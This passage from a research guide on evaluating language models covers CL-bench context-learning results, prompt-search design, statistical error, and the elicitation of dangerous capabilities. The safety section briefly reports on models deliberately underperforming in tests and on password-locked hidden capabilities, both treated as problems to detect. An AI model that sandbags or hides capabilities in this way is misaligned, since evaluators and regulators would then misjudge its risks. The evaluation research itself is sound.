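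For CL-bench, a more demanding test, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at Tencent and Fudan University asked experts to write 500 contexts, which are documents or collections of material containing knowledge that should not be in models' training data. The experts invented some of this knowledge, such as the legal system of a fictional country. They also altered real facts and definitions, or used specialised and very recent material. Each context and its tasks took about 20 hours to prepare. The average input is 10,400 tokens and the longest is 65,000.

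The 1,899 tasks fall into four categories: reasoning with specialist knowledge, applying a system of rules, carrying out a procedure, and finding patterns in data or working within a simulation. About half depend on the solutions to earlier tasks on the same context. Dou and colleagues call the ability they measure "context learning" and reserve "in-context learning" for picking up simple patterns from instructions and examples. Lampinen and colleagues propose a broader definition of in-context learning that covers both.

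The team removed the contexts from 1,000 randomly chosen tasks to check that the models needed them. GPT-5.1, the best model, then solved 0.9% of these tasks, so very little of its normal score can come from memorised answers.

Each task has an average of 16.6 yes/no checks, which the team calls rubrics. They cover facts, calculations, completeness, procedure and format. If an answer must pass *K* checks, its score is

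$$y = \prod_{k=1}^{K} c_k$$

where *c* is 1 for a check the answer passes and 0 for one it fails. A single failure therefore makes the whole task count as unsolved. GPT-5.1 does the grading. Its verdicts agreed with those of two other models more than 90% of the time, and human reviewers judged it over 90% accurate on 100 answers.

Dou and colleagues ran each model three times with its reasoning on or at high effort. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved by five of the ten:

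| Model | All tasks | Specialist knowledge | Rule systems | Procedures | Data and simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 23.7 | 25.3 | 23.7 | 23.8 | 18.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.1 | 23.7 | 19.0 | 22.6 | 15.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.1 | 18.6 | 17.2 | 21.4 | 11.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.8 | 15.5 | 17.7 | 16.4 | 10.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.2 | 13.6 | 13.8 | 14.2 | 8.0 |

The ten models solved an average of 17.2% of the tasks. They had the most trouble when the context supplied data and they had to work out the rule themselves. They did much better with written laws and regulations, where every model solved over 29% of the tasks.

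More reasoning helped only a little, raising GPT-5.1's score from 21.2% at low effort to 23.7% at high effort. Context length mattered more, with most models falling from roughly 25–35% on contexts below 4,000 tokens to 5–10% above 32,000. Longer contexts may also contain harder material, so length may not explain the whole drop.

### Ignoring the context and misusing it

Dou and colleagues sorted the errors into overlapping types. Of GPT-5.1's failed answers, 55.3% ignored something relevant in the context, 61.5% misapplied it and 35.3% broke a format requirement. Only 1.4% were refusals. The lowest-scoring models ignored the context more often, in up to 66.3% of their failures. Models at every score level misapplied it in 60.0% to 66.0% of their failures. Higher-scoring models seem to notice more of the relevant material without being much better at applying it.

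One task gave Gemini 3 Pro the manual for a fictional drone delivery system. The user wanted an urgent delivery of hazardous material in gusting wind and asked for a function that would skip the safety checks. No such function existed. Gemini correctly refused to use it, but the safe alternative it wrote left out the drone's number, its destination and a mandatory request for airspace clearance. The response passed two of the four grading checks, so it received no credit.

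A harsher case involved data on an electron in a magnetic field. GPT-5.2 correctly calculated the angle at which the electron entered the field, but didn't justify its assumption about the field's direction or give the units of the position variables. The instructions had asked for a brief justification, so the answer was incomplete. Still, this failure is weak evidence of whether GPT-5.2 could find a physical pattern in new data.

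### Twelve methods that added little

A model might score poorly on a long prompt because it failed to find the relevant passages. To test this, Zhong, Li and colleagues tried twelve existing methods on CL-bench with GPT-5.1 at medium effort (*Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, July 2026). Some methods retrieved or reorganised parts of the context. Others had the model reflect on its answer and correct it, or write a checklist and grade itself.

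Direct prompting with the full context solved 22.55% of the tasks. The twelve methods solved between 19.0% and 23.3%, and most did worse than direct prompting. Methods that select passages can discard a rule that the question doesn't mention but the answer must obey.

Zhong and colleagues say their evaluation covered the full benchmark, but all twelve scores match whole numbers of tasks out of 300 (for example, 23.33% is 70 tasks). If the methods ran on only 300 tasks, chance could shift each score by almost five points in either direction. In that case, the comparison is good evidence against large gains, but it could have missed a modest gain from any one method.

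The scores also don't show how close many failed answers came to passing. With direct prompting, GPT-5.1 passed 76.0% of the individual checks. Its failures cluster in some answers, as errors did in Arabic tagging. If they were independent, it would solve about 1% of the tasks. It failed exactly one check in 281 tasks, and passing those checks would have raised its score to about 37%.

To find out what the models miss, Zhong and colleagues divided the checks into two main groups. Content checks test whether the answer states the right facts, while specification checks test whether it follows the context's own rules about format, procedure or completeness. In one example, a model must find problems in a stream of events. A content check tests whether the model notices that an event number is missing, and a specification check tests whether it records the problem with the exact flag `Sequence_Gap_Warning`.

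Specifications made up 55.4% of the checks and content 22.6%, with the rest ambiguous. About three-quarters of the specification checks relied on rules that the user's question didn't reveal, but 95.5% could be traced to something in the supplied material, so the graders rarely enforced hidden preferences. In the 281 near misses, 75.3% of the failed checks were specifications.

Zhong and colleagues conclude that finding and following these local rules is a key bottleneck. But GPT-5.1 was no worse at local rules than at facts, passing 76.7% of specification checks and 73.4% of content checks overall. Specification checks therefore account for many of the failures partly because there are so many of them.

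These pass rates also make the headline result less discouraging. A model that passes almost three-quarters of the content checks on material it has never seen has learned a lot from the prompt. It gets everything right only 22.55% of the time, which is the relevant figure for someone who can't check the answer.

### Writing the rules down first

Zhong and colleagues used their diagnosis to design a new method, which did help. It has four steps:

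1. The model reads the task and context and lists the rules a valid answer must follow.
2. It writes a draft with this list in view.
3. It checks the draft against each rule.
4. It repairs the violations.

The model never sees the benchmark's checks for the task. Zhong and colleagues also tested parts of the method and several alternatives:

| Method, with GPT-5.1 | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Rules taken from a different task, then a draft | 19.8 |
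| Direct prompting | 22.6 |
| Generic rules, then a draft | 23.8 |
| Majority vote | 24.1 |
| Checking and repair without a list of rules | 24.3 |
| Rules from the task's own context, then a draft | 26.1 |
| All four steps | 28.1 |

Most of the gain came from listing the right rules before answering. When the model wrote its draft first and listed the rules afterwards, it scored only 23.7%, which may explain why the earlier checklist methods helped so little. The full method also raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 16.1% to 22.3% and that of the newer Qwen3.5-27B from 14.1% to 19.4%.

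The list-writing step used sample lists from other tasks to show the right level of detail. Without these samples, the four steps scored 26.7% with GPT-5.1, so a small part of the gain depended on examples. The grading also seems sound, since human reviewers agreed with 92 of 100 verdicts in which a failed answer had become a passing one. They didn't review answers that had gone from passing to failing.

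Another method, described in *From Context to Skills* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), had already produced a similar gain in April. One copy of a model invented practice tasks from a context, another attempted them and a third graded the results. Further copies studied the failures and added the missing rules and procedures to a short file. The practice tasks grew harder each round and could become unrepresentative. The researchers therefore retested every version of the file on hard and easy tasks from all rounds and kept the one with the most balanced results.

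With this file at the start of the prompt, GPT-5.1's score rose from 21.1% to 25.8%, GPT-5.2's from 18.2% to 21.4% and GPT-4.1's from 11.1% to 16.5%. The method needed no labelled data, but it needed many extra model calls for each context.

After twelve unsuccessful methods, the July study tried a different kind of prompt, which raised GPT-5.1's score of 22.55% by 5.6 points. An evaluator can't prove that a low score is a model's limit, even after supplying the full context and trying a dozen published techniques.

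### Where a low score reflects the model

Even so, GPT-5.1 with the four-step method left almost 72% of the tasks unsolved. In 83% of the checks it still failed, the model had listed the relevant requirement at least in part, but its final answer did not satisfy it. In another 14.9%, the requirement was missing from the list.

This is much stronger evidence of a real limit than a poor result from a bare instruction. In the entity labelling experiments, models often lacked the annotators' conventions until someone supplied examples or a manual. Here the model had the information, and in most of the remaining failures it had restated at least part of it. More context or a clearer prompt may not help much if the model can't reliably satisfy many requirements at once.

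Repeated attempts don't seem to remove the difficulty either. *CL-bench Life* (2026) has 405 tasks based on everyday material, such as finding the largest recurring waste of money in four months of bank statements. The best of ten models solved 19.3%. In a sample of 50 tasks, the share solved at least once rose with more attempts, but much more slowly after eight. The share solved on every attempt fell steeply, so the models were inconsistent on tasks they could sometimes do.

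The limit applies to the models and methods tested, most of them from 2025, and later models may do much better. Epoch AI's *CL-bench* page takes its results from the benchmark's public leaderboard. It uses the same scoring rule as the original results, counting a task as solved only if the answer passes every check.

Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, which includes some newer models, tests the related ability to improve over a sequence of tasks by using earlier experience. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked first with plain in-context learning, earning an average reward of 0.196 at a cost of $30.43. Running the same model in the coding agent Claude Code earned 0.185 and cost $38.60. The gap in reward is small, but the more elaborate system brought no advantage.

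Dou and colleagues did not measure how well people do on CL-bench. The experts who wrote the contexts already know the answers, and other people may lack the background to understand the material. The team suggests giving novices a fixed time to study it. Until someone does this, it is hard to tell how much of the low score reflects a weakness particular to language models and how much comes from requiring each answer to pass all its checks, an average of 16.6.

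## How to design a fuller evaluation

Few evaluators have the resources to try a dozen prompting methods, as the CL-bench researchers did, and many don't need to. How much to vary a prompt depends on what the score is for. In *Best Practice* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to decide on their purpose before choosing anything else.

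### Matching the test to the question

| Question | Test | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| What does an ordinary user get? | Many natural phrasings, no examples, default settings | Average score |
| What can a skilled developer get? | Instructions, examples, settings and formulation tuned on validation data | Score of the chosen set-up on new items |
| What could the model do at best? | The same, plus tools, repeated attempts and fine-tuning | Highest score found, as a lower bound |
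| How fast does it learn from examples? | One prompt with 0, 1, 5, 20 and 100 examples | A curve, averaged over random draws |

A zero-shot test is the right way to measure what ordinary users get, since most people type a request without examples. It also suits a developer who has no labelled data. It is useful, too, for studying whether a model can follow written guidelines on their own, because examples could hide a failure to apply them.

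The score from a single zero-shot prompt is a poor estimate of the performance users get. When Mizrahi and colleagues tested OpenAI's davinci model, its score with the benchmark's own instructions was on average 21 points above its estimated average over paraphrases. They estimated that average by picking a random paraphrase for each test item, scoring the whole test, and repeating this 20 times. With about 175 paraphrases per task, this takes roughly a ninth of the calls needed to try every paraphrase on every item.

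To measure what a skilled developer can get from each model, an evaluator has to let the prompt differ between models. As the International Network points out, a model's poor performance with one prompt is weak evidence of what it could do with a suitable one. A fair comparison therefore allows the same number of labelled items and model calls for tuning each model's prompt, instead of giving every model the same prompt.

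A zero-shot score is the starting point of the learning curve, but it can't show how fast a model learns. The examples should be random and fixed for the whole test, because retrieved examples also depend on the size of the pool. Several draws are necessary because, as in Blevins and colleagues' experiment, some random sets work better than others. Five draws at each of four set sizes, plus the zero-shot run, make 21 runs, or 4,200 calls on 200 items. If the model may already know the task, arbitrary labels or an invented scheme make the curve a better measure of learning.

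### Preparing the scorer and the data

The evaluator should correct any errors in the scoring program before comparing prompts. If the program misparses some replies, a prompt search will favour prompts whose replies it parses correctly. To check for this, the evaluator can run a few items under very different prompts, read the replies and compare the program's scores with those a person would give. The evaluator should then use the same program for every model and prompt.

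The evaluator then divides the labelled items into separate sets. As a starting point, the International Network suggests two to five items for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. It calls tuning on the final-score items one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

These percentages work badly for small benchmarks. With 200 items, the final set would contain only 40 to 60, and a measured accuracy of 60% would have a standard error (the typical error due to chance) of 6 to 8 percentage points. The International Network notes that the absolute size of the tuning set usually matters more than its percentage, so an evaluator with few items can reserve a larger share for the final test.

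### A staged search

Suppose an evaluator wants to know what a developer could get from a model on an entity-labelling task. For simplicity, the score is the percentage of sentences in which the model labels every entity correctly. The evaluator has 500 labelled sentences: 100 to use as examples, 200 for validation and 200 for the final test. The choices are:

- **Instructions:** one line, definitions of the entity types, the annotation manual, or the manual plus rules written from observed errors.
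- **Examples:** none, five random, five retrieved, or 100 random.
- **Settings:** low, medium or high reasoning effort.
- **Formulation:** tags inserted in the sentence, or a separate list of entities.

These make 4 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 96 configurations. Running all of them on the 200 validation sentences would take 19,200 calls. A staged search is much cheaper:

| Stage | Configurations | Sentences | New calls |
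|---|---|---|---|
| Change one choice at a time | 10 | 100 for validation | 1,000 |
| Combine two options for each choice | 16, with 5 already run | The same 100 | 1,100 |
| Retest the best four | 4 | The other 100 for validation | 400 |
| Final test | 3 | 200 held back | 600 |
| Total | | | 3,100 |

The search starts from a baseline that uses the one-line instruction, no examples, medium effort and inserted tags. Changing one choice at a time adds nine configurations and shows the effect of each change on its own.

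The next stage tests every combination of the baseline option and the best alternative for each of the four choices, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 configurations. The evaluator should keep the best alternative even if it scored below the baseline, because it may help when another choice also changes. In relation extraction, for instance, examples helped text-davinci-003 only with the multiple-choice formulation. Testing all 16 configurations also gives a steadier estimate of each choice's effect. Half of them include examples, and each of these has a counterpart that differs only in lacking them, so the evaluator can average eight comparisons.

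Retesting the best four configurations on new sentences eliminates some that scored well by chance. The final test compares the winner, the best zero-shot configuration and the baseline. If the winner uses examples, its lead over the best zero-shot configuration measures how much examples add once a developer has improved everything else. The best zero-shot configuration's lead over the baseline measures the effect of the other changes.

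With the same final test, the full grid would take 19,800 calls, more than six times as many as the staged search. But the staged search can miss an option that does well only in combination with others. Each early-stage score is based on 100 sentences and has a standard error of about five points, so the search finds large effects much more reliably than small ones.

Mizrahi and colleagues used a more aggressive search to estimate maximum scores. They tried all of the roughly 175 instructions on 10 items, the best 100 on another 10 and the best 10 on the rest. For 200 items, this takes 4,550 calls instead of 35,000. But a score on 10 items has a standard error of about 15 points at 60% accuracy, so the search could easily discard the best instruction. It suits a large pool of similar paraphrases, where losing the best one lowers the estimated maximum only slightly.

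The number of calls can also be a poor guide to the number of input tokens. If the instruction and test sentence take 300 tokens and each example takes 60, a prompt with 100 examples is 21 times as long as a zero-shot one. Such prompts make up a quarter of the full grid but would account for about four-fifths of its input tokens. If the 100-example option reaches the later stages, the staged search reduces tokens by a smaller percentage than it reduces calls.

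### Telling a real gain from luck

Each score in the final test has an error that depends on the number of items. For a score of 60% on 200 items, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{200}} \approx 0.035$$

or 3.5 points. If ten prompts are equally good and their errors are independent, the highest score will on average be 1.54 standard errors above the true value. The winner would therefore look about five points too good.

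As with the HELM prompts, the real inflation is smaller because the prompts share their items, so only the luck specific to each prompt makes it stand out. If every pair of prompts has a correlation of *ρ* between their item scores, the expected inflation is about

$$1.54 \times \text{SE} \times \sqrt{1 - \rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.5, this is 3.8 points.

In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured the inflation for 11 open models on mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro. When they chose a prompt and reported its score on the same items, the average scores were 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference score. But the reference gives every shortlisted prompt nearly equal weight, so a prompt that was truly better than average would also beat it. They also repeatedly split the items, choosing the prompt on some and scoring it on the others, which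 gives a better comparison. Reusing the same items gave scores 0.7 to 0.9 points higher than this, a small error unless the claimed gain is also small.

Two prompts are easier to compare when both are tested on the same items. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends a paired comparison, in which the evaluator subtracts one prompt's score from the other's on each item and calculates the standard error of those differences. Items that the model answers correctly with both prompts, or incorrectly with both, have a difference of zero.

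Suppose the baseline gets 120 of 200 sentences right and a fuller prompt gets 130 of the same 200. If the two scores are treated as independent, the 5-point difference has a standard error of 4.8 points and could easily be chance. But if the fuller prompt corrected 14 of the baseline's errors and introduced only 4 new ones, the standard error of the paired difference is 2.1 points, and the gain is much more convincing.

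Pairing helps less when a new prompt changes many individual answers. In Cheng and colleagues' GSM8K results for Llama 3.1 8B, only about half of the errors were the same with and without examples. Pairing reduces the standard error of the difference in accuracy from about 1.35 points to about 1.03.

Averaging the scores of several answers to each item reduces the effect of randomness in the model's output. In an example by Miller with items of evenly spread difficulty, two answers per item cut the variance of a score by a third and four cut it by half. Doubling the number of items also halves the variance but takes only twice as many calls, so adding new items is better when they are available. Repetition helps more in paired comparisons, where much of the variation in item difficulty already cancels out. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives a paired standard error of about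 4 points for HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, which falls to 1 or 2 points when repeated answers are averaged.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. Lowering it changes the model's behaviour and can make an uncertain answer consistently right or wrong, which increases the differences between items.

### What to report

Readers need to know how much labelled data and searching went into a score. The staged search uses up to 300 labelled sentences besides the test set, tries 21 configurations and makes 2,500 calls before the final test. Reporting only "five-shot accuracy" would leave out nearly all of this. If the winning configuration used retrieved examples, the report should also give the size of the pool they came from.

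The International Network asks evaluators to document every iteration, including what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. They should also record:

- the model version, and the company that ran it, since providers may serve the same model with different context lengths or numerical precision;
- the full prompts, temperature and reasoning effort;
- the number of attempts per item and how the evaluator combined them;
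- the scoring rule and the uncertainty of the final score.

An evaluation should report the number of attempts, because solving a task once in five tries is much easier than solving it every time. It should also report the tokens used on each item, since a prompt that gains three points but uses twenty times as many tokens may be useless for a high-volume application.

*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmark papers, of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. Official guidance is recent. The US standards agency NIST announced a draft guide to automated benchmarks in January 2026 (*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*), and the International Network's document builds on it.

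### When a low score is evidence of safety

Evaluations of dangerous capabilities test whether a model could, for example, help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. Developers can use low scores to argue that a model is safe to release. If the evaluators prompted the model poorly, more skilled users may later find that it can do things it failed to do in the test. A score that is too high also causes problems, such as unnecessary restrictions or delay, but these are usually easier to reverse.

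The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) applies to general-purpose AI models that could pose large-scale risks. Developers who sign it commit to elicitation that is at least state of the art and minimises the risk of underestimating the model. They must also guard against a model deliberately underperforming in tests. The code mentions prompt engineering, fine-tuning, tools and adjusting the computation a model can use.

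The code requires evaluators, at minimum, to match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario under study, and to match the model's expected use, for instance by giving it the same tools it will have in a product. Evaluation teams should have access to the model version with the fewest safety restrictions, and enough engineering support to find bugs and refusals that artificially lower scores. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for evaluating most risks.

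The code doesn't prescribe a number of prompts, examples or attempts, so what counts as "state of the art" can change as methods improve. Signing it is voluntary. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and enforcement of the Act's rules for these models was due to begin in August 2026.

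METR (2024), a research organisation that evaluates advanced models, recommends working on development tasks first and sorting the model's failures by how easily further work would fix them. A refusal, a badly formatted answer or a bug that cuts off the instructions is a spurious failure, because it can lower a score greatly without reflecting the model's skill. Evaluators should correct for such failures even in the final test, by rerunning the task or counting it as a success. Misunderstanding a difficult technical idea is a real failure, which evaluators should try to overcome on the development tasks but must count as a failure in the final test.

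METR also considers a task buggy if its ambiguous instructions lead the model to a reasonable answer that scores badly. By that standard, the article in "The Dutch embassy" would not count against the model.

Correcting failures after seeing the test results is poor practice in an ordinary benchmark because it can inflate the score, but it is easier to defend when underestimating the model is the greater danger. METR's *autonomy evals guide* acknowledges that the method may overestimate a model if evaluators treat real failures as spurious. When METR published its guidelines, it described them as reasoned guesses and had not yet run a full evaluation under them.

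The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) summarises the checklist it uses in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. Researchers establish a baseline, run a pilot study, keep test data out of development, and report failed attempts as well as successful ones. They also use elicitation experiments to estimate what attackers with different skills, expertise and computing resources could get from a model.

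Prompting can't always reveal a hidden ability. *The Elicitation Game* trained models to show certain capabilities only when the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover those capabilities without it. Fine-tuning worked best, and few-shot prompting worked moderately well. A safety evaluation that relies on prompts alone may therefore miss capabilities that an attacker with access to the weights could recover.

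### The effect of a larger budget

AISI has also measured how scores depend on the number of tokens a model may use on a task. These tests mostly involve agents, which use tools and work in many steps, so the budgets are far larger than for labelling a sentence. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, about 8% of the tasks in a cybersecurity suite were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. No model completed a simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours with fewer than 30 million tokens.

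Raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased AISI's estimate of how long a task the leading models could complete 80% of the time, from about two hours of a skilled person's work to about 14. AISI therefore recommends plotting the score against the token budget. If the curve is still rising at the end of the test, the final score is only a lower bound.

Larger budgets don't always help. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model's performance levelled off within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) likewise found that feedback on whether an answer was correct helped most where it let the model keep searching. In cybersecurity, attackers can often see whether an attempt worked, so a test that withholds this feedback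 may underestimate the risk.

Developers disclose their elicitation methods in different ways. The Future of Life Institute, in *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), compared eight developers' disclosures with the EU code. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic had reported flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests and results from five attempts in some tests related to chemical, biological and similar weapons. In 2026, Ulurmak and Kurban reviewed public evidence on ten models, including system cards (developers' reports on a model's testing), and noted that organisations still use different protocols, attempt budgets, judges and reporting conventions. Two low scores from different developers may therefore reflect very different amounts of effort.

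### Deciding when to stop

An evaluator who tries to find everything a model can do, or to prove that it lacks a capability, has no natural stopping point, because there is always another prompt, tool or round of training to try. The evaluation can have a stopping point if it aims to show only that people with certain resources are unlikely to obtain the capability.

The *Code of Practice for GPAI* takes this approach by tying elicitation to the abilities of likely misusers. It defines elicitation in terms of capabilities that "can likely be attained", rather than every capability that might exist. Its security rules describe one possible adversary as the equivalent of about ten experienced professionals working for several months with a budget of up to €1 million. Evaluators could use a similar profile to decide how much effort to put into elicitation. They would need to revise the limit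 regularly, because falling token prices let the same attacker buy more attempts each year.

METR proposes a stopping rule. Evaluators first fix every spurious failure on the development tasks. They can then stop once they have addressed all the major types of failure, or once they have addressed the five most important causes and found new ones replacing them. They add a safety margin for improvements others might make later, and declare that they know of no easy way to raise the score dramatically.

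AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", found by raising the budget until further increases no longer help a model solve harder tasks. This could show when more computation has stopped helping with a given method, but it can't rule out a better method, such as the one that finally raised GPT-5.1's score on CL-bench.

METR suggests checking the evaluators' judgement by having a second team try to raise the score substantially. If that team quickly finds a large improvement, the first team stopped too early or set too small a safety margin. METR also recommends comparing the predicted capabilities with what the model later does.
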